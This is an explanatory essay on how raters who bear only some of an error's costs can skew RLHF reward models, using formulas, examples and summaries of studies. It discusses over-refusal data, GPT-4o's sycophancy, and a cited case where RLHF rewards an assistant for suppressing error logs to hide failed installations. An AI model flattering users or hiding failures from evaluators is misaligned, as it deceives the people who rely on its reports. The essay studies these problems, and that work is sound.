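# Human feedback from people who bear only some of an error's costs

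## Whose mistakes hurt whom

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system to produce outputs that score highly on a reward learned from the judgments of people called raters. Raters often suffer the harm from one kind of mistake but little of the harm from the other. If this imbalance changes their ratings, it can also change the system that developers train on those ratings.

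Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the best way to recover deleted messages from a phone. The phone belongs to someone else, whose private conversations the user wants to expose. The chatbot declines, and the user clicks thumbs-down. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) used this request and motive in a survey for *Let Them Down Easy!*. They also paired the request with an innocent motive, in which a relative wants to rescue family photos and messages that someone deleted by accident. Their participants filled in rating scales, so the clicks here are only an illustration. If refused, the relative would probably click thumbs-down too. A developer who sees the clicks but not the motives can't tell that only the relative's complaint points to a mistake.

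Refusing the relative is a false alarm, which means blocking, refusing, flagging or escalating something harmless. When a language model refuses a request that was safe to answer, researchers call the error over-refusal. Answering the snoop would be a miss, which means letting through something harmful. People in manufacturing and software usually call this an escaped defect. A user feels a refusal at once, but a miss harms the phone's owner rather than the snoop. The owner is a third party, someone who is affected by an output but neither asked for it nor rated it.

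A rater's cost share is the fraction of an error's total cost that counts in the rater's judgment. It can be high even when the rater has nothing personal to lose, because a user may care about the phone's owner, and a paid rater may have instructions to protect people like the owner. The cost shares for the two errors help set the rater's decision threshold, which is the probability of harm above which the rater prefers a refusal.

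### From a click to a trained model

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide RLHF into three steps:

1. The developer samples outputs from a model and collects people's judgments of them, often by asking which of two outputs is better.
2. The developer fits a reward model, which gives each output a score, so that the scores reproduce the judgments as closely as possible.
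3. The developer trains the original model by reinforcement learning to produce outputs that score highly, usually with a penalty for straying far from its starting behaviour.

Coyne (2026) points out in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that when several people judge the same output, the developer must also combine their answers, for instance by majority vote, before fitting the reward model.

RLHF is now one of several training stages, alongside training on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable solutions (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). AI-generated feedback has replaced some human ratings, but Lambert reports that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

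The most common reward model rests on the Bradley-Terry formula. If outputs A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

Only the gap between the scores matters, so adding the same number to both changes nothing. Fitting the model means choosing the scores that make the observed choices most probable.

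Suppose 80 of 100 users choose an answer to the phone question over a refusal. The best-fitting gap between the two scores is $\ln(80/20) \approx 1.39$ in favour of answering. If only 40 of 100 raters who give full weight to phone owners' losses choose the answer, the gap becomes $\ln(40/60) \approx -0.41$, and the refusal scores higher. Each reward model exactly reproduces how often its own raters chose each response. A developer who checks only how well the scores fit the data therefore cannot tell that one set of raters left out the phone owners' losses.

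Reinforcement learning can then widen the difference. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the ideal result of training with the standard penalty: the probability of each output is proportional to its starting probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the output's score and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. If a model starts out answering the phone question half the time and $\beta$ is 0.5, it would end up answering 94 percent of the time with the first group's scores and 31 percent of the time with the second group's. Real training has many possible outputs and seldom reaches the ideal, but a four-to-one majority among raters can become near-uniform behaviour in a model in the same way.

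Zeng and colleagues set out one standard derivation of the formula, in which each rater perceives an output's score plus random noise that is independent from one output to the next. With enough comparisons, the fit recovers the scores despite this noise. But when nearly all the raters ignore a cost, their choices shift in the same direction every time. The fitted scores include that shift, and collecting more ratings from the same people only makes the estimate of the shifted scores more precise.

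Developers can use a single thumbs-down even though it is not a comparison. Lambert describes algorithms that train models directly on up-or-down signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a further reward signal when it updated GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT.

RLHF treats what raters prefer as a measure of what is good. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces how costs, rewards and preferences, which began as separate ideas in separate fields, came to play the same role in RLHF. In control engineering, where much of the mathematics originated, a designer could write down the goal, for example the least energy that a physical system can use. A preference has no such fixed reference, and it covers only the costs that the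 person who holds it takes into account.

### Who rates, and which error they feel

Paid annotators work to written instructions, and their employers check the work. According to Lambert, professional workforces produce the data for the most popular language models, and it is still unclear whether these workers follow the instructions or their own values. Users rate in passing and for their own reasons. Anthropic, for example, tells users of its chatbot Claude that it may train models on conversations they rate with the thumbs buttons. A professional may become a rater without meaning to. This happens when a nurse silences an alarm or an engineer closes an alert, the software logs the decision, and a developer later uses the log as labels.

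How much a rater's personal stake should worry a developer depends on what the ratings are for, and Coyne distinguishes three purposes. Annotators may extend the designers' own judgment to new cases. Their personal costs should then have no influence on the labels, and a designer who spots any can overrule the label. Ratings may instead serve as evidence of some fact, such as whether an output is harmful, in which case a lopsided stake biases the evidence. Or raters may have authority to decide how the system should behave, which Coyne says requires a random or representative selection of the population. A pool made up only of people who wanted an answer would fail that requirement, even if they all voted sincerely.

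The table sets out the usual stakes in six settings.

| Case | Who rates | Error the rater feels | Error the rater mostly does not feel | Who bears the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals rated by users | Chatbot user | False alarm: no answer to a harmless request | Miss: an answer that helps someone do harm | The victim of that harm |
| Refusals trained with paid raters | Paid annotator | Miss: approving text that the instructions forbid | False alarm: a needless refusal | The user who needed the answer |
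| Personal advice | User who describes a conflict | False alarm: criticism of conduct that was fine | Miss: approval of conduct that hurts someone | The partner, relative or colleague on the other side |
| Content moderation | Paid annotator or moderator | Whichever error falls on the rater's own group | The error that falls on other groups | Targets of posts that stay up, or authors of posts that come down |
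| Medical triage | Nurse or doctor whose decisions enter a log | False alarm: an interruption or a wasted examination | Miss: a sick patient whom nobody escalates | The patient |
| Code review and fault alerts | Developer or on-call engineer | False alarm: a warning about sound code or a healthy system | Miss: an escaped defect | The software's users, or the team that repairs it |

Users and paid annotators appear in opposite positions on the same question, so human feedback has no general tendency to make a system too permissive or too cautious. The entries are also assumptions about typical raters, and some raters don't fit them. A doctor who has been sued over a missed diagnosis feels misses acutely, and an engineer who must repair defects at night bears much of the burden they cause.

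### Other causes of the same ratings

Skewed ratings do not prove that the raters escaped a cost, because they may have been unable to see the error. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged a robotic hand from flat images while it learned to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, because from that angle the raters could not distinguish this from reaching for it. A second camera would fix these ratings, but better information would not fix the snoop's thumbs-down, since the snoop already knows whose phone it is. Triage can involve both problems, because a nurse may bear little of the cost of a missed case and may also never hear of it.

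In other cases the error does harm the rater, but only later. Someone who enjoys flattering advice today may regret it next month. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That is a sensible remedy for delayed harm, but it does nothing when the harm never reaches the rater. For example, a user who has read someone else's messages may be just as satisfied a month later.

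A pool of inconsistent raters can look much like a pool of raters who are not hurt when they miss a harmful request. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, found an annotator who rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In a second dataset, where annotators scored how harmful a request was, 16.7 percent of the ratings on equivalent requests differed by more than 30 points. The less consistent annotators also gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, so the inconsistencies did not cancel out. Removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of the requests. Repeating questions helps to separate inconsistency from uneven stakes, since a rater who is hurt more by one kind of error than the other should lean the same way each time.

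### Three claims to keep apart

To show that one-sided stakes have distorted a system, one needs separate evidence that the rater's costs are lopsided, that the ratings shift as a result, and that a system trained on those ratings shifts too.

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, compared conversations in which the same chatbot happened to refuse or to answer nearly identical requests. For about half of the models whose effects could be measured precisely, a refusal lowered the chance that the user would write again by 3 to 17 percentage points. The others showed no distinguishable effect. This is good evidence that refusals often put users off, but the study did not measure any harm the answers might have done to other people, and leaving a conversation is different from rating it.

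Ratings can be skewed even when the raters have no real stake in the outcome. The participants in the study by Zheng and colleagues favoured full compliance even when the researchers had assigned them a malicious motive, but they were playing a role and stood to gain nothing from the answer. Their ratings are consistent with the idea that people who ask for something dislike a refusal, but cannot show that they favoured compliance because the harm would fall on others. A test of that would have people with different stakes rate the same output, given the same information.

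After OpenAI added the thumbs data, GPT-4o became noticeably more sycophantic (more inclined to agree with or affirm its users without good reason). The same update changed how the model handled memory and recent data, and OpenAI judged that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The episode therefore suggests that skewed ratings can make a model more sycophantic, but it does not isolate their effect. It also suggests that skewed ratings may leave a model almost unchanged if a stronger signal outweighs them.

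Even ratings that do reach the model may do little damage. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) analyses RLHF that pools everyone's data and ignores who supplied it. In that setting, welfare suffers where the training data systematically misrepresent something that also matters socially when the system is used. A bias confined to requests that hardly anyone makes, or that hardly affect anyone, would do little harm.

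One also can't infer what raters rewarded from how a model behaves. Casper and colleagues note that sycophancy also appears in language models trained without RLHF, and that it is unclear how much RLHF causes it. A chatbot that sides with its user against an absent third party may have learned to do so from its raters, or from the text it was trained on before anyone rated it.

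## How unequal cost shares change a label and a learned reward

Suppose a rater must decide whether a model should block a request or allow it. The rater thinks the request is harmful with probability $p$. A false alarm costs everyone involved a total of $F$, and a miss costs them a total of $M$. The rater bears a share $a$ of the cost of a false alarm and a share $b$ of the cost of a miss. For now, assume that correct decisions cost nothing.

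As the rater counts costs, blocking has an expected cost of $(1-p)aF$ and letting the request through has an expected cost of $pbM$. The rater therefore blocks when

$$p > t = \frac{aF}{aF + bM}.$$

The role of the two shares is easier to see if we write the threshold as odds:

$$\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{a}{b} \cdot \frac{F}{M}.$$

The shares affect a rater's threshold only through their ratio. If $a = b$, they cancel, so a rater who counts one percent of each cost has the same threshold as one who counts all of both. A rater with so little at stake may read carelessly, which makes the labels less reliable but doesn't necessarily bias them towards blocking or allowing.

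Let $F = 1$ and $M = 9$, so a miss does nine times as much damage as a false alarm. The right threshold is then 0.10. The table shows how the threshold and the average loss per request change with the shares.

| Rater | $a$ | $b$ | Threshold | Loss if harm probabilities run evenly from 0 to 1 | Loss if they run evenly from 0 to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts both costs in full | 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
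| Counts one percent of each | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Mostly feels false alarms | 1 | 0.1 | 0.53 | 1.36 | 0.45 |
| Mostly feels misses | 0.1 | 1 | 0.011 | 0.49 | 0.85 |

The first loss column comes from adding up the misses below the threshold and the false alarms above it:

$$L(t) = \int_0^t pM\,dp + \int_t^1 (1-p)F\,dp = \frac{Mt^2 + F(1-t)^2}{2}.$$

The loss grows with the square of the distance from the right threshold. If a rater is affected mostly by misses, the threshold can fall only from 0.10 to zero, where everything is blocked and the loss is only 0.50. If a rater is affected mostly by false alarms, the threshold can move much further from 0.10, so the loss can be much larger.

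The ranking reverses in the last column, where no request has more than a 10 percent chance of being harmful. The best policy there is to let everything through, as the permissive rater does. The cautious rater blocks 89 percent of the requests and nearly doubles the loss. To know which skew does more damage, a developer therefore needs to know how risky the requests are as well as the cost shares.

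A rater can lose something from a correct decision, as the snoop in the phone example does when the chatbot rightly refuses. *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* sets out the standard formula for an ideal decision-maker, which allows for this by giving a separate payoff to each of the four combinations of decision and fact. If the rater privately gains $g$ when a harmful request goes through, the threshold becomes $aF/(aF + bM - g)$. Once $g$ exceeds $bM$, the rater wants an answer however certain the harm is. With $b = 0.1$ and $M = 9$, this happens when the private gain is above 0.9, a tenth of the damage done.

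### How far payoffs move people

Psychologists have studied how closely people follow such formulas, mostly with simple perceptual tasks in which the experimenter controls the payoffs. In signal detection theory, which they developed in the 1950s, a person makes a judgment by comparing a noisy piece of evidence with a criterion, the point at which the person switches from one answer to the other. When two answers are equally likely to be correct, the criterion that earns the most is $\ln(\beta)/d'$, where $\beta$ is the ratio of the payoffs and $d'$ measures how well the person can tell the two cases apart. A criterion of zero ignores the payoffs.

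Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, asked 319 people to judge which of two briefly shown squares contained more dots. In some trials, a correct answer earned three points on one side and one point on the other, and wrong answers earned nothing. To earn the most, a participant should pick the one-point side only when at least 75 percent sure of it, which is also what the threshold formula gives for costs of 3 and 1. The best criterion for a typical participant was 0.67 to 0.74 from neutral, depending on the trial type, but the median participant moved only 0.19 to 0.30. This corresponds to picking the one-point side when at least roughly 60 percent sure of it.

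Participants shifted their criteria further when the experimenters told them that one side was three times as likely to be correct, although the best shift was the same. Their median criteria were then 0.55 to 0.75 from neutral, while the best values were 0.76 to 0.95. People in this task responded more to information about which side was probably correct than to information about payoffs. However, they got no feedback after each trial, so they had little chance to learn that a larger shift would earn more.

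Experiments since the 1960s have found that people adjust too little to unequal payoffs. When offered three-to-one payoffs, they typically settle on a criterion between the one that earns the most points and the one that gives the most correct answers. One explanation is that people value being right as well as earning points.

Suppose that raters of risky requests behaved in the same way, and that the costs they count moved their thresholds only a third of the way, in log odds, from 0.50 to the value the formula gives. In the example with $F = 1$ and $M = 9$, the rater who counts both costs in full would have a threshold of 0.32 instead of 0.10. The rater who mostly feels false alarms would be at 0.51, and the one who mostly feels misses would be at 0.18, the closest of the three to the correct threshold of 0.10. Unequal shares would still shift the labels, but by less than the formula predicts.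 These numbers are only illustrative, because judging dots is very different from judging harm, but they suggest that a threshold that is too high is weak evidence that the rater escaped the cost of a miss.

### Concern for others, instructions and duty

Let $w$ be the weight that a rater gives to other people's losses compared with their own. A user who bears the whole cost of a false alarm and none of the cost of a miss has $a = 1$ and $b = w$. In the running example, a weight of 0.1 puts the threshold at 0.53, a weight of 0.5 lowers it to 0.18, and a weight of 1 restores it to 0.10. Moderate altruism can therefore remove most of the distortion. An annotator who bears neither cost has $a = b = w$ and, if the formula holds, sets the right threshold whenever $w > 0$.

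Instructions can override the effect of annotators' personal stakes. If an employer tells annotators to reject anything with more than a 10 percent chance of harm, and they can estimate that chance and follow the instruction, their own stakes no longer affect their labels, though the employer's may. An employer who penalizes annotators only for missed violations gives them a new stake in avoiding that error but not in avoiding wrongful rejections.

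Professional duty usually leads people to give more weight to missed cases, and many doctors would feel responsible for a miss even without the threat of a lawsuit. Some duties are fixed rules, such as a protocol that requires an urgent heart test for every patient with chest pain. A nurse who follows such a rule gives the same label at any probability of harm, so changing the nurse's stake would not change the label.

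### From a threshold to a score

For the learned scores, the size of the difference between the counted costs matters as well as its sign. Suppose that three in ten people who ask how to recover deleted messages from a phone are snoops, and that raters see only the request. If raters choose by the Bradley-Terry formula, with their counted costs as the scores, then the learned gap in favour of answering is

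$$r_{\text{answer}} - r_{\text{refuse}} = (1-p)aF - pbM.$$

With $p = 0.3$ and the same costs as before, raters who count both costs in full produce a gap of $-2.0$ and choose the answer 12 percent of the time. Raters who mainly bear the cost of false alarms ($a = 1$, $b = 0.1$) produce a gap of $+0.43$ and choose it 61 percent of the time, so the unequal shares reverse the sign of the reward.

Equal shares also matter when they are small. If raters count a tenth of each cost, the gap is only $-0.2$ and they choose the answer 45 percent of the time. Refusing still scores higher, but by so little that reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the starting model would barely change the model.

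### When the raters disagree

Suppose a developer pools labels from 100 raters. Of these, 80 are affected mostly by false alarms, and 20 give full weight to both costs. Together, the 100 raters choose the answer 51 percent of the time.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* proves that, under three assumptions, pooled training on such a mixture produces a model with the same expected effect on people's welfare as a lottery. For each question, the lottery draws at random one of the people who labeled it and does what that person would choose. The assumptions are that each person's utility is a weighted sum of fixed features of an output, that labelers choose by the Bradley-Terry formula, and that each question comes up as often in training as in use.

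The proof is short. Let $\alpha$ be the difference in features between two candidate outputs, let $c$ be 1 if the labeler picked the first and 0 if not, and let $\theta$ be the weights that training fits. The best fit satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha\left(c - \sigma(\alpha \cdot \theta)\right)\right] = 0.$$

So the model delivers the same features on average as the labelers' own choices would. Everyone's welfare is a weighted sum of those features, so it is also the same on average. These averages are over all the questions, and the model may differ from its labelers on any one of them.

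A phone owner who never labels anything is never drawn in the lottery, so their losses affect the model only if some labelers care about them. This can happen without anyone deciding to exclude phone owners, because the choice of labelers sets how much weight each person gets.

The lottery describes a model that picks each output with the probability that the learned scores imply. In the example, such a model answers the phone question 51 percent of the time. A model that always picks the highest-scoring output would answer it every time, because an output with a 51 percent probability has the highest score. Training with a weaker penalty pushes a model towards always picking the highest-scoring output.

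Neither result reflects how strongly the raters feel. Averaged over all 100 raters, the gap between the two responses is $0.8 \times 0.43 - 0.2 \times 2.0 = -0.056$, which slightly favours refusing, but the 80 raters with mild preferences outvote the 20 with strong ones. The same paper shows that letting a randomly drawn person decide can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible welfare. The worst cases arise when a few people feel very strongly and a large majority leans weakly the other way.

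The paper's four datasets, on kidney allocation, food distribution, chatbot responses and trolley problems, did not show this extreme pattern. Uneven stakes could naturally produce it, because a refusal mildly annoys many users while a harmful answer may ruin a few victims. Those victims may not be in the pool at all. Limits on how much anyone may lose, which the paper also studies, would have to be based on something other than a count of the labels.

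*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) explains more generally how the strength of a preference gets lost. It defines hidden context as anything that influences the feedback but is not an input to the reward model. A rater's cost share is hidden context, because the model receives a request and a response but no information about who will bear the costs of an error.

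They prove that a standard reward model ranks outputs by their Borda count, which is the average probability that a rater prefers an output to another from the same set. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can assign any score to any output. The Borda count follows the majority when there are two outputs, but it may not when there are three. Suppose a chatbot could give full instructions for recovering the messages, advise the user to contact the manufacturer with proof of ownership, or refuse. Sixty percent of raters rank the responses in that order. The other 40 percent put the manufacturer first, refusal second and full instructions last. Full instructions are preferred to each alternative by 60 percent of raters, so their average is 0.60. The manufacturer response is preferred to full instructions by 40 percent and to refusal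 by everyone, so its average is 0.70 and it gets the highest score. An and Du (2026) observe in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that developers adopt a voting rule in this way even when they mean to stay neutral about how to combine preferences.

The Borda ranking matches the ranking by average utility if hidden context acts like independent noise with the same distribution for every output. Unequal cost shares violate this condition because how much a rater cares about victims strongly affects how they value a risky answer but has little effect on how they value a refusal. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method that uses only comparisons can recover average utility in every case, so a developer cannot fix the problem just by collecting more comparisons.

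Their experiment shows what happens when raters attend to only one kind of error. They used a public dataset in which some raters had compared responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, and trained a reward model on each part and on both together. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response. The helpfulness model gave the harmful response a higher reward than the safe one for 52.4 percent of the jailbreaks, the harmlessness model for 3.7 percent and the combined model for 25.1 percent. But the harmlessness model was no better than chance at identifying the more helpful answer to ordinary requests, with 49.5 percent accuracy. The raters' focus clearly affected the rewards, though it came from their instructions and not from their personal stakes. The researchers did not train a chatbot with these rewards.

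They also built reward models that estimate a range of scores for each output. When they judged each output by the bottom of its range, one version preferred the harmful response in 13.4 percent of the jailbreaks, down from 32.1 percent, and remained just as accurate about helpfulness. This worked because the two groups of raters disagreed about harmful responses, which widened the range. If every rater had ignored harm, there would have been little disagreement to detect. In one version of the method, the features of the outputs explained 89 percent of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data but only 53 percent for the combined data. The ordinary reward model trained on the helpfulness data preferred the harmful response most often, even though those data looked the cleanest by this measure.

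### When the reward leaves a cost out

If $b$ is zero for every rater, the learned reward omits the third party's loss. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analyse what happens when a system optimizes an objective that leaves out something people value. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, but the system's objective includes only some of them. Because of a shared constraint, the system cannot keep raising one attribute without eventually lowering another.

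They prove that if the system settles at an optimum, every attribute missing from its objective has fallen to its lowest possible value, because otherwise the system could trade a little more of that attribute for something the objective rewards. A second theorem gives conditions under which full optimization drives welfare below any given level. Roughly, moving the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad, and some unmentioned attribute must be able to fall far enough.

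Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a recommendation system whose designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The best outcome puts each at 5, for a total of 20. If none can fall below zero and the system maximizes only revenue plus engagement quality, it raises those two to about 7.1 each and drives the others to zero, for a total of 14.1. Giving the neglected attributes a tenth of their proper weight, as raters with $b = 0.1$ might, raises the total only to about 15.5. Underweighting attributes can therefore do nearly as much damage as omitting them, although the unlimited losses in the theorem depend on a complete omission and on attributes that can keep falling.

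The argument also depends on a trade-off in which improving what the system optimizes makes the omitted cost worse. A chatbot can become clearer or more polite without hurting any third party, and if it left the attributes missing from its objective unchanged, every gain in that objective would be a real gain. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model also stops training well before the extreme the theorems describe.

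A small error in the learned reward can stop an AI agent that acts over many steps from pursuing its goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can reach a valuable goal, but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If the learned reward also gives a twentieth of the goal's reward for waiting at an intermediate step, an agent that maximizes its average reward waits there and never pursues the goal. The error in this example is rewarding a means as if it were an end, not neglecting a victim. The example also doesn't apply to a single chatbot reply, which has no intermediate step where the chatbot could wait.

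### Costs that raters do not see

A rater lets a request through when the estimated probability of harm is below a threshold. Not bearing a cost changes the rater's threshold, while not seeing it changes the rater's estimate of the probability. Suppose the true probability of harm is 0.30 and the right threshold is 0.10. One rater uses the right threshold but never hears about bad outcomes and estimates the probability at 0.05. Another knows the probability is 0.30 but uses a threshold of 0.53. Both let the request through, but only the first would change the label on learning the true probability.

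Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, formalize the case of the first rater. Their evaluator cares about exactly the right things but sees only an observation $o$ of what the system did. The evaluator forms a belief $B(s \mid o)$ about what really happened, $s$, and judges the output by its expected true value $G$:

$$\text{unseen costs:} \quad \sum_s B(s \mid o)\,G(s).$$

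For a rater who sees everything but counts only part of the costs, the corresponding judgment is

$$\text{unborne costs:} \quad -aF(s) - bM(s),$$

where $F(s)$ and $M(s)$ are the costs of any false alarm or miss in $s$. If the evaluator in the first formula could see everything, the belief would settle on the truth and the judgment would equal $G(s)$. The second formula would stay as it is.

The two problems also give a model different incentives. In one example from Lang and colleagues, an assistant installs software and can suppress error messages, while the evaluator sees only a log. If the evaluator doesn't suspect suppression strongly enough when the log shows no errors, RLHF rewards the assistant for hiding failed installations. More generally, suppose that what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees, and that RLHF favours a suboptimal policy over an optimal one. Lang and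 colleagues prove that, compared with the optimal policy, the favoured one must make the evaluator overestimate its results by more, sacrifice real value to stop the evaluator underestimating them, or both. They call the first deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. An example of overjustification is printing long logs that the evaluator would rather not read. A model trained by raters who know about a harm and don't mind it has no need to hide it.

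Developers can sometimes correct for unseen costs by modelling what the evaluator believes. In four small simulated settings where ordinary RLHF chose the wrong action, a version given the evaluator's beliefs chose the right one in three, although the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck. The correction can fail because two different values for $G$ may lead to the same feedback. Costs the rater does not bear can create the same ambiguity. If $b$ is small but known, a developer could in principle scale the rater's concern for victims back up. If $b$ is zero, a miss that costs nine and a miss that costs nine thousand produce identical ratings, so the developer cannot tell them apart from the ratings alone.

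## Chatbot users who rate refusals

If chatbot users count only their own losses, they should rate refusals poorly even when a refusal protected someone else. Researchers have repeatedly found that users dislike refusals, but it is much harder to show that they do so because someone else is harmed when a chatbot fails to refuse a harmful request.

### Votes in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models, and vote for one or declare a tie. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 of these comparisons, each with a single prompt. Pasch labelled 3,500 answers by hand and used them to train a classifier, which sorted the rest and was right about 88 percent of the time in a test. The categories included ethical refusals, which cite safety, law or morality, and technical refusals, which cite something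 the model cannot do, such as look up today's gold price.

Ethical refusals won 8 percent of their comparisons, technical refusals 16 percent and ordinary answers 36 percent. Against ordinary answers, ethical refusals won 4 percent of the time and technical refusals 13 percent. After Pasch adjusted for the models involved, the length of each answer and its similarity to the prompt, an ethical refusal still lowered the chance of winning by about 37 percentage points, and a technical one by 21.

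Both kinds of refusal leave the user without an answer, so that can't explain why ethical refusals did worse. Pasch suggests that an ethical refusal can sound like a moral judgment of the user, whereas people accept a technical limit as part of the product. Wording did matter, since ethical refusals that were one standard deviation longer won about 9 points more often. Being lectured also burdens the user, but a developer could remove that burden by rewriting the refusal, without changing which requests the model refuses.

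Many of the refusals may have been wrong. OpenAI's moderation tool, which checks text for categories such as hate and illegal activity, flagged only 796 of the 2,655 prompts that led to ethical refusals. The other 70 percent often involved things like light-hearted jokes or cheating in video games. A user who votes against a refusal to tell a harmless joke is reporting a false alarm. Only votes against correct refusals could show that users neglect other people's losses.

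Ethical refusals won 11 percent of comparisons and lost 43 percent on flagged prompts, compared with 7 percent and 55 percent on unflagged prompts. Users were therefore more tolerant of refusals when the request looked harmful, as one would expect if they gave some weight to possible victims. But the other model is also more likely to refuse a plainly harmful request, and voters may well call two refusals a tie. Ties made up 45 percent of results on flagged prompts and 38 percent on the rest, and these figures do not adjust for what the other model did.

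Even a reward model trained only on the votes on flagged prompts would penalize refusals, though less than one trained on the votes on unflagged prompts. If we exclude ties and treat the average opponent as a single alternative, the Bradley-Terry gap between a refusal and that alternative is $\ln(11/43) \approx -1.36$ on flagged prompts and $\ln(7/55) \approx -2.06$ on unflagged ones.

A flag is only a rough guide to whether a refusal was right, because the tool checks a prompt's wording, not the user's reason for writing it. The voters are also unusual, since many people visit the Arena to test models. Someone who types a dangerous request just to see which model will answer loses little when one declines.

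### Judges that lose nothing from a refusal

In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch (2025) had two language models, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, judge the same pairs of answers. A language model has no use for the answer, so it loses nothing when a reply is a refusal. The table gives the percentage of wins, losses and ties for each kind of reply.

| Reply | Users (win / loss / tie) | GPT-4o (win / loss / tie) | Llama 3 70B (win / loss / tie) |
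|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36 / 33 / 31 | 46 / 44 / 9 | 50 / 47 / 3 |
| Ethical refusal | 8 / 51 / 41 | 31 / 50 / 19 | 27 / 58 / 15 |
| Technical refusal | 16 / 46 / 39 | 27 / 59 / 14 | 24 / 66 / 9 |

The jump from 8 to 31 percent overstates the disagreement, because the model judges declared far fewer ties and so gave more wins to every kind of reply. Wins per loss is a fairer measure. For ethical refusals, it was 0.16 with users, 0.62 with GPT-4o and 0.46 with Llama. For technical refusals, the figures were much closer, at 0.35, 0.45 and 0.37. After adjusting for length and the opponent's reply, Pasch found that an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 32 percentage points with users, 12 with GPT-4o and 23 with Llama. GPT-4o penalized technical refusals about as much as users did, and Llama penalized them more.

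We would expect this pattern if users bear a larger share of the losses from some errors than from others. A technical refusal protects nobody, so a judge who counts everyone's losses has no more reason to like it than the user does. An ethical refusal may protect a third party, so the judge and the user should disagree about it.

Pasch's own explanation fits the figures just as well. Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and a model trained this way may favour refusals when it acts as a judge, even a refusal to tell a harmless joke. Comparing judges with users separately on harmful and harmless requests could test the two explanations. If the judges count harm that users leave out, they should disagree with users mostly on the harmful requests. Pasch did not split the judges' verdicts this way, so the study shows that the choice of judge changes the labels, but not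 that the user's stake is the reason.

### Assigned motives and false answers

An experimenter can remove the uncertainty about motives by assigning them. Zheng and colleagues had 480 participants each judge eight replies, for a total of 3,840 judgments. One neutral query asked for classic jokes. The motive was either to fill a light-hearted coffee-table book or to find jokes that someone could use to offend particular groups. The reply was one of five types:

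- a flat refusal;
- a refusal with a reason;
- a redirection to a safer topic;
- partial compliance, which gives general information without usable detail and never says that it is holding anything back;
- full compliance.

Participants rated each reply on seven-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness, appropriateness and frustration. They rated full compliance best. Partial compliance came second, lowering positive ratings by less than half as much as a flat refusal did. Developers who want gentler refusals may welcome this result, but a reply that users like because they don't notice the refusal is less honest than one that openly declines.

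The assigned motive had almost no effect on the ratings, which depended most on whether the reply matched what the participant thought the model should do. Participants assigned a malicious motive reacted somewhat worse to refusals than those assigned an innocent one.

That is odd if participants cared at all about the victims. Someone told that their own motive is malicious knows that a refusal cannot be a false alarm, so they should prefer an answer only if they gain more from it than the part of the victims' loss that they take into account. The participants gained nothing in reality, but they may have imagined a gain as part of the role.

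The harm was also mostly imaginary, because Zheng and colleagues screened every reply to make sure it contained nothing harmful. A participant who preferred full compliance was therefore approving something like an ordinary list of jokes. Participants also rated how well the reply served the stated motive, and even a justified refusal can hardly score well on that. These ratings are weak evidence that people would knowingly approve a dangerous answer.

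If people disliked refusals mainly because someone else suffers when a chatbot answers wrongly, they should mind refusals less when they would suffer from the error themselves. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied such a case in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*. They showed 599 participants 18 replies to questions on topics such as health, law and finance. Some replies were correct, and others were hallucinations, which are plausible but false answers. Depending on the group, none, two or four were refusals.

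Participants rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5. They were most satisfied with correct answers, then with hallucinations, and least with refusals, although they rated the hallucinations 0.82 points less accurate than the correct answers. Answers, true or false, scored almost two points higher on average than refusals. No third party was involved, so people can evidently dislike refusals strongly even when they are the ones a false answer would mislead.

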